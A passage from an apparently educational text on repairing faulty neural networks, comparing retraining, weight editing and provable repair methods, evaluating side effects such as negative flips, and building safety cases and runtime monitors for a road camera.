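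FSGMix alters the existing training images:

1. Collect a small sample of failures.
2. Estimate how failures of this kind are distributed.
3. Use the estimate to set the type and strength of the alterations.
4. Make two altered versions of every training image, so that 50,000 images become 150,000.
5. Continue training the network on the enlarged set.

DeepRepair copies the look of the failures:

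1. Collect failures and analyse what they have in common.
2. Build a style-transfer model, which redraws one image in the style of another.
3. Use it to redraw other images so that they resemble the failures.
4. Continue training on the redrawn images.

HUDD needs access to the network's internals and a supply of extra images, but those images are real. DeepRepair suits failures that share an appearance, such as fog or dusk. It is unlikely to help if the camera misses people pushing bicycles, because the training images then lack the right content rather than the right style. Redrawing an X-ray could also erase a faint sign of disease, which would make the image's label wrong. None of the three methods corrects wrong labels.

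Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights and takes much less computation than starting again. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, note that even SqueezeNet, an image classifier with only 727,626 weights, takes days or weeks to train from scratch. The original data may also be unavailable for retraining because it is private, lost or deleted at someone's request. But a network fine-tuned only on its failures tends to forget what it learned before, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call drawdown. Including the original images in fine-tuning reduces drawdown, if the developer still has them.

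### Corrected movements for robots

When a robot drops a cup, the correct answer is a whole sequence of movements, so the developer needs a demonstration of how to pick it up. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLAMotor*, automated this for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements:

1. Generate random scenes in a simulator. Keep those that are far from the training data, as measured by the model's internal activity, and drop near-duplicates.
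2. Run the robot model in these scenes and record the failures.
3. Have a general-purpose AI model (GPT-5-mini) analyse each failure and choose a sequence from 16 predefined corrections, such as estimating the object's position again or changing the width of the gripper.
4. Carry out the sequence in the simulator and check whether the object ended up in the right place. If it did not, return to step 3 with a description of what went wrong.
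5. Add the successful movements to the original training data and fine-tune the robot model.

The check in step 4 uses the simulator's exact positions, so a mistaken diagnosis by GPT-5-mini wastes time but does not put a failed movement into the training data.

The team repaired three models. The models passed 92 of 1,200 simulated tests before the repair and 683 of 1,200 after it. The two sets of tests contained different scenes, and those in the first set were selected as likely to cause failure, so part of the difference may come from the tests. It is also impossible to tell whether the repaired models still pass the 92 tests that the originals passed.

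The experiment with a real robot arm is a fairer comparison because it tested both versions of the model on the same 80 scenes. The original failed in all of them, and the repaired version succeeded in 46, although all its new training data came from the simulator. It did best at picking up objects (15 of 20) and worst at putting one object into another (8 of 20). The team tested only one of the three models on the real arm.

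Liao and colleagues also inspected the simulated tests that still failed. Most involved jitter that pushed the object out of place or erratic movements that made the camera lose sight of it. They attributed these problems to the models' design or training process, which extra demonstrations can't correct.

### Finding the weights to change

Retraining alters every weight, including those that worked well. Weight editing is meant to change only the weights responsible for the failures, which must first be found, a step called fault localisation.

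*Arachne* (2019) presents one of the first such tools. It uses both failing and passing inputs, and looks for weights that affect the failures more than the successes. A simple measure of this is

r(w) = (average size of ∂L/∂w over the failures) / (average size of ∂L/∂w over the successes).

If a weight's averages are 0.8 and 0.1, r is 8, and changing that weight should affect the failures far more than the rest. A weight with averages of 0.9 and 0.9 affects the failures more, but changing it would disturb everything else just as much. According to *NeuRecover*, Arachne considers only the weights that feed into the last layer, because a network can have millions of weights.

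*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) presents CARE, which looks for neurons that cause a network's failures. A neuron may be active whenever the network fails without contributing to the failure. To test whether it contributes, one can fix its output at different values and observe whether the errors change. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cautions that such calculations can be slow.

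Both tools then search for new values with particle swarm optimisation (a later version of Arachne uses a different search):

1. Create a set of candidates, each with a value for every suspect weight.
2. Put each candidate's values into the network, and count the failures it corrects and the successes it breaks.
3. Move each candidate partly towards the best values it has had so far and partly towards the best that any candidate has found.
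4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the best candidate.

With 100 candidates, 100 rounds and 1,000 inputs, the search takes 10 million runs of the network. Because it depends only on the results of those runs, the developer can include almost anything in the score, such as a heavier penalty for missing a child.

### Shapley-guided repair

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a method that locates faulty neurons with Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team. Suppose a wrong class scores 0 without neurons A and B, 0.2 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.5. The value for B is 0.4. An exact calculation for 20 neurons would need about a million combinations, so SHARPEN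 approximates the values in one backward pass through the network. It then searches for new weights with an algorithm that learns which weights should change together.

To check that the localisation mattered, the team also edited randomly chosen neurons in a CIFAR-10 network. This reduced an attack's success rate by only 0.5%, compared with 95% when they edited the neurons SHARPEN had chosen.

Before repair, adversarial attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the CIFAR-10 network and 70% on a network for German traffic signs. SHARPEN cut these rates by 95.0% and 99.8%, to about 4% and 0.1%, and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than 1%. CARE did almost as well, cutting the rates by 90.1% and 96.2% and reducing accuracy by about 2%.

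These figures are weak evidence of how well the repaired network would resist a determined attacker. The team made the altered images with one-step FGSM before the repair, then used some of them for the repair and the rest for the test. An attacker could calculate new perturbations for the repaired network, and could use PGD.

SHARPEN can also remove backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker plants through the training data. A backdoored sign reader might read any sign with a certain mark on it as a 20 km/h limit. On the largest network tested, CARE took about 11 hours and reduced the success of three backdoor attacks by less than 2%. SHARPEN took three minutes and reduced it by between 87% and almost 100%, though in one case accuracy fell by 11.3%. But SHARPEN finds the neurons to repair by comparing the faulty network with a clean version from before the attack, and a developer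 who still had that version could use it instead.

### Changing the activity instead of the weights

Ben Hmida and colleagues correct neurons' outputs while the network runs, without changing its weights. Their system records how strongly each neuron activates for ordinary and attacked images, and represents each run as a graph. A second network learns to distinguish the two kinds of graph, which reveals the neurons and connections that differ most. The repair switches off neurons that respond only to attacked images and moves the outputs of other suspicious neurons to their typical values for ordinary images. It keeps a change only if accuracy on attacked images rises by more than accuracy on ordinary images falls.

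The method had less effect on the larger CIFAR-10 network, whose many weights and varied activity made typical values hard to choose. The team therefore added a detector and applied the repair only to images it flagged as attacked. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy before and after a repair based on FGSM images.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 84.5% |
| FGSM | 11.1% | 64.7% |
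| PGD | 3.1% | 65.9% |
| APGD with a different cost | 4.1% | 23.8% |
| SPSA (no gradients) | 24.1% | 42.3% |
| Square Attack | 4.1% | 27.3% |
| SIT (no gradients) | 0.8% | 12.0% |

The paper describes the loss of ordinary accuracy as 1% to 2%, but here it is 3.5 points. The repaired network's accuracy under SIT is 12%, so its robust accuracy can be no higher. The network also resists PGD slightly better than FGSM, which is a warning sign of a weak test. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If they used that full amount, 65% accuracy would be suspiciously high, since the best network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% against changes limited to about a tenth of that size. A developer should attack the network again with the repair and the detector in place before trusting these gains.

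The results suggest that the right layers to repair depend on the failure. In a digit classifier, changing only the first layer raised accuracy under FGSM from about 5% to 64%, and changing all three layers raised it to 73%. But in one of the backdoored networks, Sun and colleagues found the largest differences in the last two layers. A tool that edits only the last layer would change the right part of the network for that backdoor but probably not for the FGSM attack.

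### One edit worked by hand

The last layer of a network is simple enough to repair on paper. Suppose it calculates a score w·h, where h holds the outputs of the previous layer and w = (0.5, −0.4). A positive score means "pedestrian". For one pedestrian, h = (1, 2), and the score is

0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.3.

The developer wants a score of at least 0.1, so the edit Δ has to add 0.4. The smallest edit, measured by its Euclidean length, points in the same direction as h:

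Δ = 0.4 · h / (h·h) = 0.4 · (1, 2) / 5 = (0.08, 0.16).

The new weights are (0.58, −0.24), and the score is now 0.1. But a lamp post with h = (2, 2.8), which the network had correctly scored at −0.12, now scores 0.49 and is misclassified as a pedestrian.

The developer can add a second requirement, that the lamp post score at most −0.1. The smallest edit that meets both requirements is (−0.9, 0.65), which is six times as long as the edit that met only the first. The two inputs point in almost the same direction, so only a large edit can give them scores of opposite sign. Both weights change sign, to (−0.4, 0.25), and the network now misclassifies another pedestrian, with h = (2, 1).

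| Input h | Correct answer | Original score | After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | pedestrian | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (2, 2.8) | lamp post | −0.12 | 0.49 | −0.10 |
| (2, 1) | pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.55 |

Adding a third requirement for this pedestrian doesn't help, because no weights satisfy all three. The lamp post's values are a sum of the two pedestrians' values:

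(2, 2.8) = 1.2 · (1, 2) + 0.4 · (2, 1).

The lamp post's score is therefore 1.2 times the first pedestrian's score plus 0.4 times the second's. If both pedestrians' scores are positive, so is the lamp post's. The fault lies in an earlier layer, which gives lamp posts and pedestrians such similar values.

### Repairs with guarantees

Requirements like these form a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of weights. The solver either finds the smallest edit that meets every requirement or proves that no edit can. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that gradient descent can't provide such a proof. If fine-tuning fails, a different setting might still have worked.

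Earlier layers are harder to repair because a weight there affects both how strongly a neuron responds and whether it is active at all, so the output can bend abruptly as the weight changes. Their method, PRDNN, makes two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The second calculates the output, and the developer edits one layer of this copy. Since the edit can't switch neurons on or off, the output changes linearly with that layer's weights, and the repair is again a linear program. PRDNN minimises either the sum of the changes or the largest single change, rather than the Euclidean length used above.

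The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a digit classifier whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% when artificial fog is added to the images. The images between a clear digit and its foggy version form a line, and a ReLU network divides this line into segments on which it behaves linearly. If the repaired network classifies both ends of a segment correctly, it also classifies everything between them correctly, so the solver needs to consider only the end points. This is practical for lines in large networks and for flat surfaces in medium-sized ones, but a set of images that varies in many ways is much harder to divide.

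Every guarantee of this kind covers only the listed inputs or those in the stated set. In the worked edit, the solver would have guaranteed the first two rows of the table even though the third went wrong. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that changing weights to repair one input can alter the answer for another, however far apart the two are.

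In tests by Sun and colleagues, APRNN, a later repair method based on linear programming, reduced the success of adversarial attacks on the traffic-sign network by 96.7%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 99% to about 65%. On the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy barely fell, but attack success on new examples dropped by only 68.6%.

Fu and Li propose adding a patch to the network instead of changing its weights. Their method, REASSURE, repairs one of a ReLU network's linear regions at a time. In their example, the output is

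y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

and it must stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The repair has three steps:

1. Find the region around the failure in which the same neurons are active. Here both are, so y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 throughout the region.
2. Use a linear program to find the smallest correction that keeps the output within limits everywhere in the region. The result is −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7.
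3. Add a small support network that equals 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside it, so that the correction applies only there.

At (0, 0.9), for instance, the second neuron is inactive, and the output stays at 0.8. The method is guaranteed to correct the whole region without changing the outputs for distant inputs or causing violations in neighbouring regions that already met the requirement. It works only for ReLU networks.

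The developer learns more about unlisted inputs from repairing a whole region than from repairing single points, but only about inputs inside that region. In an image network, the regions can be so small that an image and its FGSM version lie in different ones. A patch for one dusk photograph may therefore not cover a slightly altered copy, let alone a photograph of another pedestrian. The developer also has to know that one answer is right for the whole region. The developer still needs new dusk images to find out how the repaired camera handles dusk in general.

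### Language models and real products

Most of the evidence for weight editing comes from image classifiers and small networks for tabular data. You et al. find that current repair methods work less well as models become larger and more complex, and call for better methods for large language models. Sun et al. leave language models to future work because their localisation step would require too much computation.

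The closest case in these studies is VLAMotor, which repaired OpenVLA-7B, a robot model that follows written instructions. But it used fine-tuning, tested that model only in simulation, and corrected movements rather than text. A company that rents a language model for its clinical notes usually can't edit the weights. It can fine-tune the model if the supplier allows it, or rely on the sources and checks described for hallucination.

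Companies seem to use few of these methods in real products. You et al. cite a recent interview study in which practitioners gave two reasons why their companies had not adopted them. The practitioners did not trust the published results, because researchers had tested the methods under different conditions and had sometimes used part of the test data for the repair. They also feared that a repair would correct the known failures but make the model less robust, less fair, or wrong on cases that the old model got right.

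## Checking a repair before release

A repaired road camera may recognise 150 of the 200 pedestrians at dusk that it used to miss. The developer can't release it on that evidence, because the repair used those same 200 images and may have changed the answer for thousands of others. A check before release could go as follows:

1. Write down a limit for every property that matters, before anyone runs the repaired network on the test data.
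2. Use one set of data to make the repairs, a second to choose among them, and a third to test the chosen one.
3. Run the old and new networks on the same test inputs, and list every input on which one is right and the other wrong.
4. Look at the cases that the repair broke, and grade the harm each could do.
5. Repeat the attack tests, with perturbations calculated for the new network, and measure error rates in each subgroup again.
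6. Measure how long the new network takes. Changing the weights leaves the amount of calculation the same, but a patch, a detector or a second network adds to it.
7. Rerun the simulated scenarios that the car used to pass, because engineers tuned the tracker and the braking software to the old network's outputs.

The limits come first because a developer who has already seen a small loss at night, after weeks of work on dusk, can easily find reasons to accept it. For the camera they might look like this (the dusk and sticker limits come from the hazard analysis, and the others are illustrative):

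| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians at dusk | The camera recognises at least 99% in time, in encounters that the repair did not use |
| Newly missed pedestrians | At most 1 in 1,000 encounters, over all conditions |
| Adults and children | The camera misses at most 1% of either group |
| Stickers on signs | The car exceeds the true limit on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches |
| Speed | Each frame takes at most 33 milliseconds |

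The second limit is expensive to check. As with the signed notes, it takes about 3,000 cases, here encounters without a single new miss.

### Separate data for repairing, choosing and testing

If the 200 failures come from a test set of 10,000 images and the developer uses them to repair the network, the network can memorise all 200 and gain two percentage points on that test set without getting any better at recognising pedestrians on the road. Researchers call this data leakage. According to You et al., the original evaluations of FSGMix and DeepRepair, among others, used validation or test data in ways that can cause it. Research on correcting how a network is built and trained, rather than editing its weights, has had a related problem. According to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), earlier evaluations did not check that the model performed better after the correction.

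Choosing among repairs also requires data separate from the final test set. If 16 repaired networks all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer tests each on a different random sample of 1,000 images, the highest score will be about 1.7 percentage points too high on average, by chance. The effect is smaller when all 16 are tested on the same images, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together. Testing the chosen network on new images removes this bias. If it fails that test and the developer revises it, the test set has influenced the repair, so the next final test needs new data.

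Images of one encounter belong in one set. Otherwise the final test contains near-copies of frames that the repair has already used.

You et al. applied these rules to 16 repair methods, which makes their study the best evidence on what repairs do. They found 36 published methods but excluded one as too old and 19 that they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt. For each remaining method, they first reproduced the published results, then ran the method with its default settings three times on each of five image datasets. They made half of each original test set available for repairs and kept the other half for the final test.

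| Images | Network | Layers | Test images | Errors before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet5 | 8 | 5,000 | 105 |
| UTKFace (faces) | FaceNet | 11 | 1,976 | 191 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | VGG16 | 42 | 5,000 | 689 |
| CIFAR10S (the same, some without colour) | ResNet18 | 69 | 10,000 | 3,446 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 25,000 | 7,075 |

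In the ImageNet experiment, the team took the validation images from the training data but used a pretrained network, presumably trained on those same images. The validation images are therefore a poor guide for choosing among repairs, though this doesn't affect the final test.

### Comparing the old and new networks input by input

Editable Training shows most clearly why accuracy isn't enough to judge a repair. The method retrains a network so that later corrections should disturb its other answers as little as possible. Before the repair, the CIFAR10S network labelled 6,554 of 10,000 images correctly. The repair corrected 1,257 of the 3,446 errors (36.49%) but made 1,245 correct answers wrong (12.45% of all 10,000). Accuracy therefore rose by only 0.12 percentage points, or 12 images, even though the repair had changed whether a quarter of the answers were right.

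An answer that was right before a repair and wrong after it is called a negative flip. If A is the old accuracy, the new one is

A′ = A + (repair rate) · (1 − A) − (negative flip rate).

The factor 1 − A is there because the repair rate is a share of the old errors, while the negative flip rate is a share of all inputs. The formula for the repair rate in the paper by You and colleagues divides by all inputs instead, but their results can't have come from that formula. Only 34.46% of the CIFAR10S images were wrong to begin with, so a repair rate of 36.49% would be impossible. Read as shares of the errors, the reported rates reproduce the printed accuracies. (The text gives the flip rate as 12.39% instead of the table's 12.45%, a difference of six images.)

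Comparing answers input by input also shows whether a gain in accuracy could be due to chance. If a repair corrects b answers and breaks c among n inputs, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is about 1.96 · √(b + c) / n at 95% confidence. For Editable Training, this margin is one percentage point, far more than the gain of 0.12 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

The next table shows how many answers changed on the same 10,000 images for six of the methods. Apricot trains many networks on parts of the data and moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the networks that answer correctly. GenMuNN makes random changes to suspicious weights and keeps the best versions.

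| Method | Errors corrected | Right answers broken | Broken per 100 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable Training | 1,257 | 1,245 | 99 |
| HUDD | 987 | 659 | 67 |
| Arachne | 148 | 163 | 110 |
| Apricot | 90 | 133 | 147 |
| FSGMix | 59 | 49 | 83 |
| GenMuNN | 0 | 0 | – |

HUDD did best here, raising accuracy by 3.3 points in about three hours. Editable Training needed 323 hours.

### What sixteen methods achieved

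Five datasets and 16 methods make 80 combinations, of which 63 produced a usable result. In ten of the other 17, the method didn't suit the network or the data. In two it failed, and in five it reduced accuracy by more than 10%. You and colleagues count only 11 of the 63 usable results in which a method corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, though their table seems to contain 12. On either count, a developer who picked a method at random would have had less than a one-in-five chance of a worthwhile repair.

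Methods that adjust the whole network corrected the most errors, with an average repair rate of 14.82%, compared with 7.32% for methods that edit neurons and 5.99% for those that edit layers. Simple means of the figures in the table are different, at about 19.5%, 7.2% and 4.9%, but the order is the same. The lead of the whole-network methods is less secure than it looks, because all five repairs that ruined a network were of this kind and the averages presumably leave them out, as the table gives no repair rate for them. Averaging over datasets also gives the 105 errors on digits as much weight as the 7,075 on ImageNet, and Apricot corrected over 70% of the digit errors.

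On larger networks, Apricot did much worse. It corrected 2.62% of the errors on CIFAR10S and ruined the ImageNet network. Arachne ran on ImageNet for almost eight hours, corrected about 24 of the 7,075 errors and made about 28 correct answers wrong. Network size may not be the only reason for this decline, because each dataset had only one network and the larger networks had harder images. HUDD, FSGMix and DeepRepair all handled ImageNet.

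Three methods, GenMuNN, VERE and FSGMix, never reduced accuracy on any dataset they ran on. However, GenMuNN corrected nothing on four of the five datasets, VERE could run on only one, and FSGMix's gains were at most 0.25%.

*Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents models that predict which of a network's answers a repair will correct and which it will break, to help developers decide whether to try a method at all. Such predictions could save developers days of computing on a repair that would fail, but any repair they choose would still have to pass the final test.

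### Side effects on robustness and fairness

HUDD made the networks easier to attack on all five datasets. The attack success rate rose by between 4% and 9% of its previous value on four of them and by 0.04% on ImageNet. You et al. suggest that the network adapts too closely to the few failures it retrains on. In their table, Arachne also made attacks more successful on all five datasets, by between 1% and 5%.

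These changes are hard to interpret because the attack was weak. It fooled the original CIFAR10 network on about 65% of the images, whereas AutoAttack leaves conventionally trained networks with a robust accuracy of zero at practically the same budget. The networks may therefore have been defenceless before and after the repair. (The printed formula for attack success doesn't match the results either. One reported rate is 99.7%, but by that formula it couldn't exceed the repaired network's accuracy, which was about 96.6%.)

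Improvements measured with a weak attack are also doubtful. Apricot reduced attack success on CIFAR10 from 65% to 21%, a surprising gain for a method not designed to resist attacks. A tester should check whether it had merely hidden the gradients. On the face images, Apricot made attacks more successful. You et al. recommend Apricot and Editable Training where robustness matters and call Editable Training the most stable choice, but that judgement rests on two datasets, and Editable Training ruined the network on the other three.

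The team measured fairness by averaging the gaps between two groups in true and false positive rates. The groups differed by race in the face images and by whether the picture had colour in CIFAR10S. 3M-DNN, one of the methods that edit layers, widened the average gap on the faces by 44%, from about 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. This was the largest relative change in the study. HUDD widened the gap on CIFAR10S by 7%, from 31.9 to 34.1 points, which is a larger absolute change. Under a limit of "at most 10% worse", the first repair would have failed and the second would have passed, which is another reason to set limits on the rates themselves.

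*FairFLRep* (2025) reports a similar side effect with Arachne, which occasionally made a network less fair. The paper proposes a repair method that considers fairness both when finding the faulty weights and when changing them, and finds that this gives more consistent results across groups.

No method was best on every measure. For each measure, You et al. grouped methods whose results did not differ significantly. HUDD was in the top group for accuracy, repair rate and fairness but in the bottom group for robustness. Editable Training was in the top group for repair rate and robustness but in the bottom group for negative flips and computing time. Before choosing a method, a team has to decide which weaknesses the product can tolerate.

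### Why a new error can be worse than an old one

Counting corrected and broken answers gives old and new errors equal weight, but people learn where a system fails. You et al. give the example of doctors who are used to a diagnostic program. After an update, the program makes mistakes they have never seen, and they misdiagnose a patient because they rely on their experience with the old version.

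The effect can outweigh a real improvement. For example, a note-writing tool might make 30 serious errors in 1,000 drafts, all in doses for children. The doctors who use it know this and check those doses, so they catch 90% of the errors and miss 3. After a repair, the tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, 10 in children's doses and 10 in allergies, which it used to get right. If the doctors still catch 90% of the dose errors but only 30% of the allergy errors, they miss 1 + 7 = 8. More than twice as many errors then reach patients, even though the tool makes a third fewer.

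Other software can depend in the same way on how a network usually behaves. If a tracker ignores detections with a confidence below 60%, a repair that leaves the network just as accurate but lowers its confidence scores can make the tracker discard real pedestrians. Testing the network alone won't reveal this.

Negative flips are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The developer should count them, grade them by harm and check whether they cluster in one kind of case. Users need to know where the new version is worse as well as where it is better. If doctors use the software and there are only a few, clustered flips, a warning may be enough until the doctors have adjusted. In a driverless car nobody can adjust, so the developer has to correct the new failures or keep the old version.

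### Running the old and new networks together

Instead of replacing the old network, a program can run it alongside the new one and combine their answers. If the old network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the new one gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6, and the program correctly reports a pedestrian. This avoids the negative flip that the new network alone would have caused.

You et al. tested several such rules. Some combine the confidence of the two networks. Another takes the most frequent label, but two networks that disagree always tie, so in practice it follows the more confident one. Others first estimate how reliable each network is on the given input by adding noise to the image or switching off random neurons and measuring how much the answer varies. If labelled data are available, a rule can also rescale each network's confidence to better match how often the network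 is right, since it would otherwise choose a badly calibrated network's answer too often.

You et al. tried the rules on five repaired networks, one for each dataset, and describe in detail the results for a face classifier repaired with Apricot. Combining the old and new versions of the classifier reduced negative flips, attack success and the fairness gap compared with the repaired version alone, and accuracy stayed fairly high. The other four networks showed similar trends. They point out that this method reduces the side effects of a repair without addressing their cause.

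The rules can also undo corrections. For 7,811 of the 10,000 images in the Editable Training example, at least one version of the CIFAR10S network was right, so a rule that always chose the right version would reach 78% accuracy. A real rule can use only the networks' confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. If the camera's old network labels a pedestrian at dusk as a lamp post with 97% confidence, and the new one labels it as a pedestrian with 80% confidence, the average still favours the lamp post.

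Running two networks on every frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second takes 60 runs a second instead of 30, and the rules that add noise need many more. The developer also has to test the two networks together, using attacks calculated against both at once.

A related idea is to combine two repairs. HybridRepair, which retrains a network on newly labelled examples from sparsely covered parts of the data, corrected largely different errors from Apricot. You et al. suggest letting repaired networks vote, but they have not shown that this preserves both sets of corrections.

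### Why developers rarely use these methods

The complaints about unequal tests and side effects in the previous section come from *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*, an interview study by some of the same researchers, You and Wang. Some practitioners also worried about how widely the methods apply and how long they take. The comparison of 16 methods supports much of this. More than a fifth of the combinations failed, and Apricot took over nine days on the ordinary CIFAR10 photographs.

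The comparison covered only image classifiers, so its results may not carry over to models that steer, transcribe or write. The team ran the methods with default or lightly adapted settings, and careful tuning might improve the results. None of the networks was part of a product in use, so the study can't show whether negative flips confused anyone or whether the surrounding software caught them.

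Repair tools may also not suit how people work. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn and Yang gave 18 practitioners a scenario with a failing computer-vision model, and the practitioners approached it in very different ways. A tool that requires a tidy list of failures and a separate repair set will suit only some of them.

*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports scepticism about tools that test, debug and repair a network automatically. One interviewee said that the more such a tool tries to do, "the more assumptions it has to make", and the sooner one of them fails. Another thought such tools would be hard to maintain as data and applications change. The evidence is thin, since the researchers interviewed only four academics, only one of whom mentioned industry experience.

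Their interviewees described simpler remedies, such as checking the input data by hand. One found that a network was especially bad at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, then collected more data with such names and retrained it. Retraining needs no special tool, but it is still a repair. In the comparison by You and colleagues, methods that adjusted the whole network had the highest average rate of negative flips, 1.94% of all test inputs. A developer who retrains a network for one group of names should therefore check how well it recognises all the others.

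## Building the safety case

Once a repaired road camera has passed its checks, the developer still has to explain, in a safety case, why the results justify letting a car set its speed by what the camera reads. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim precise enough to be wrong. "The camera is robust" is too vague, because nobody could say which result would refute it. A better claim for the traffic-sign camera is that on mapped city streets, by day or at dusk, the car exceeds the true limit because of a misread sign at most once in a million hours. The developer divides this into smaller claims until a test, a proof or a record can support each one directly:

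1. The car passes about five speed-limit signs an hour.
2. The camera reads too high a limit on at most 1 in 50,000 approaches.
3. The map holds the correct limit for at least 99% of signs, and the car ignores any reading above it.
4. With stickers on up to 10% of a sign's face, the car exceeds the true limit on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the main one. For the first three claims, it is a multiplication, 5 × 1/50,000 × 1/100, which gives one in a million. The multiplication is valid only if the map is as reliable for the signs that the camera misreads as for all the others. Roadworks break that assumption, because a temporary sign may look unlike the training images and is also missing from the map. The conclusion could be wrong even if all three numbers are correct, so a reviewer has to check the argument as carefully as the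 test reports.

The table shows what the developer could offer as evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled recordings of whole approaches | How often the camera misreads signs in the conditions sampled | Conditions and sign types missing from the recordings |
| Separate results for dusk, rain and each sign type | No listed condition is much worse than the average | Combinations that nobody listed |
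| Metamorphic tests | Readings stay the same when the image gets darker | Readings that are wrong every time |
| Patch attacks on the network | An upper limit on accuracy under attack | Stronger attacks, and whether the car would act on the error |
| Formal verification | No pixel change within the budget alters the reading of one image | Stickers, fog and other images (and no tool managed a proof for the sign networks in the 2026 competition) |
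| Simulation | How the tracker, map and planning software respond to a misread sign | Whether real cameras and roads behave the same way |
| Printed stickers on a test track | The effect of those stickers on the real car | Other stickers, weather and speeds |
| Comparison of the old and new networks | Which readings the repair made worse | Errors that both versions make |

The developer also needs to set a pass mark for each result before testing. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai. The developer first states the largest acceptable drop in performance at a given strength of disturbance, such as two percentage points under a certain amount of blur. A tool then blurs the test images, and the developer compares the model's results on the blurred images with its results on the originals.

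If the loss is slightly too large, the procedure lets the developer weaken the disturbance until the model passes. This is a good way to find out how much blur the model can tolerate, but the safety case must still record that the model failed the original requirement. Otherwise, the requirement is in effect lowered to whatever the model can meet. Confiance.ai tried the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual checks in factories. Awadid and Robert can't publish the results because they are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the procedure works.

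### How much failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a system has passed n trials without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The earlier figures of 300 encounters and 3,000 signed notes come from this formula. To support a limit of one failure per million hours, the developer needs three million hours without a failure, which would take a single car 342 years of driving nonstop. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

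A fleet would reach three million hours sooner. At an average of 20 mph, the two million miles that Waymo's cars drove each week would take about 100,000 hours, so three million hours would take 30 weeks. But the hours must all be driven with the same software, so strictly the count restarts after every change that could affect the failure in question. In August 2025, Waymo released the software that mishandled school buses, and it began installing the correction 11 weeks later.

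Dividing the claim reduces the amount of testing needed. At five signs an hour, three million hours contain 15 million approaches. If the map is right for 99% of signs, the developer needs only 150,000 approaches without a misreading, or 30,000 hours. The entire reduction depends on the assumption that the map and the camera fail independently. Dividing the claim also lowers confidence, because if the claims about the camera and the map each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

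### Why this limit does not apply to an attacker

The formula assumes that inputs occur at random. Suppose that on one sign in a billion, dirt and damage form a pattern that makes the network read 80. A test of 150,000 approaches would almost certainly miss that sign. But an attacker who calculates the pattern can print it and put it on a sign, where the failure rate is then close to 100%. The same print may work on every car that uses the network, so one discovery can cause many failures in a short time.

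Hours without incident in ordinary traffic show only that few people attacked the cars successfully during that time. The fourth claim therefore needs its own evidence from attacks adapted to the defence, tests of the whole car and an estimate of what a working attack would cost. This evidence can go out of date even if the car stays the same, because someone may publish a better attack. The safety case should list the attacks tested and set a date for retesting with newer ones.

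### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Since testing leaves some risk, the product needs safeguards that work while it is in use. One is a runtime monitor, which checks an ML component and triggers a fallback when the component's output should not be relied on. A common design gives each image a familiarity score and raises an alarm if the score is too low. The simplest score is the network's highest class probability.

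A monitor can miss an unfamiliar image or raise a false alarm on a familiar one. Moving its threshold reduces one error and increases the other, so researchers usually set the threshold to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images and count the misses. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images from a different collection. The simplest score missed 34.7% of these images, and an improved score missed 4.3%.

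The miss rate depends heavily on the network and on the unfamiliar images. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested another CIFAR-10 network on six other sets of images. The simplest score missed 51% of these images on average, and their proposed score missed 33%.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a car, because at 30 frames a second it produces 5,400 false alarms an hour. The program could wait for ten alarms in a row before reacting, but a single odd, harmless shop window might trigger all ten. Waiting also uses up time that the car may need for braking.

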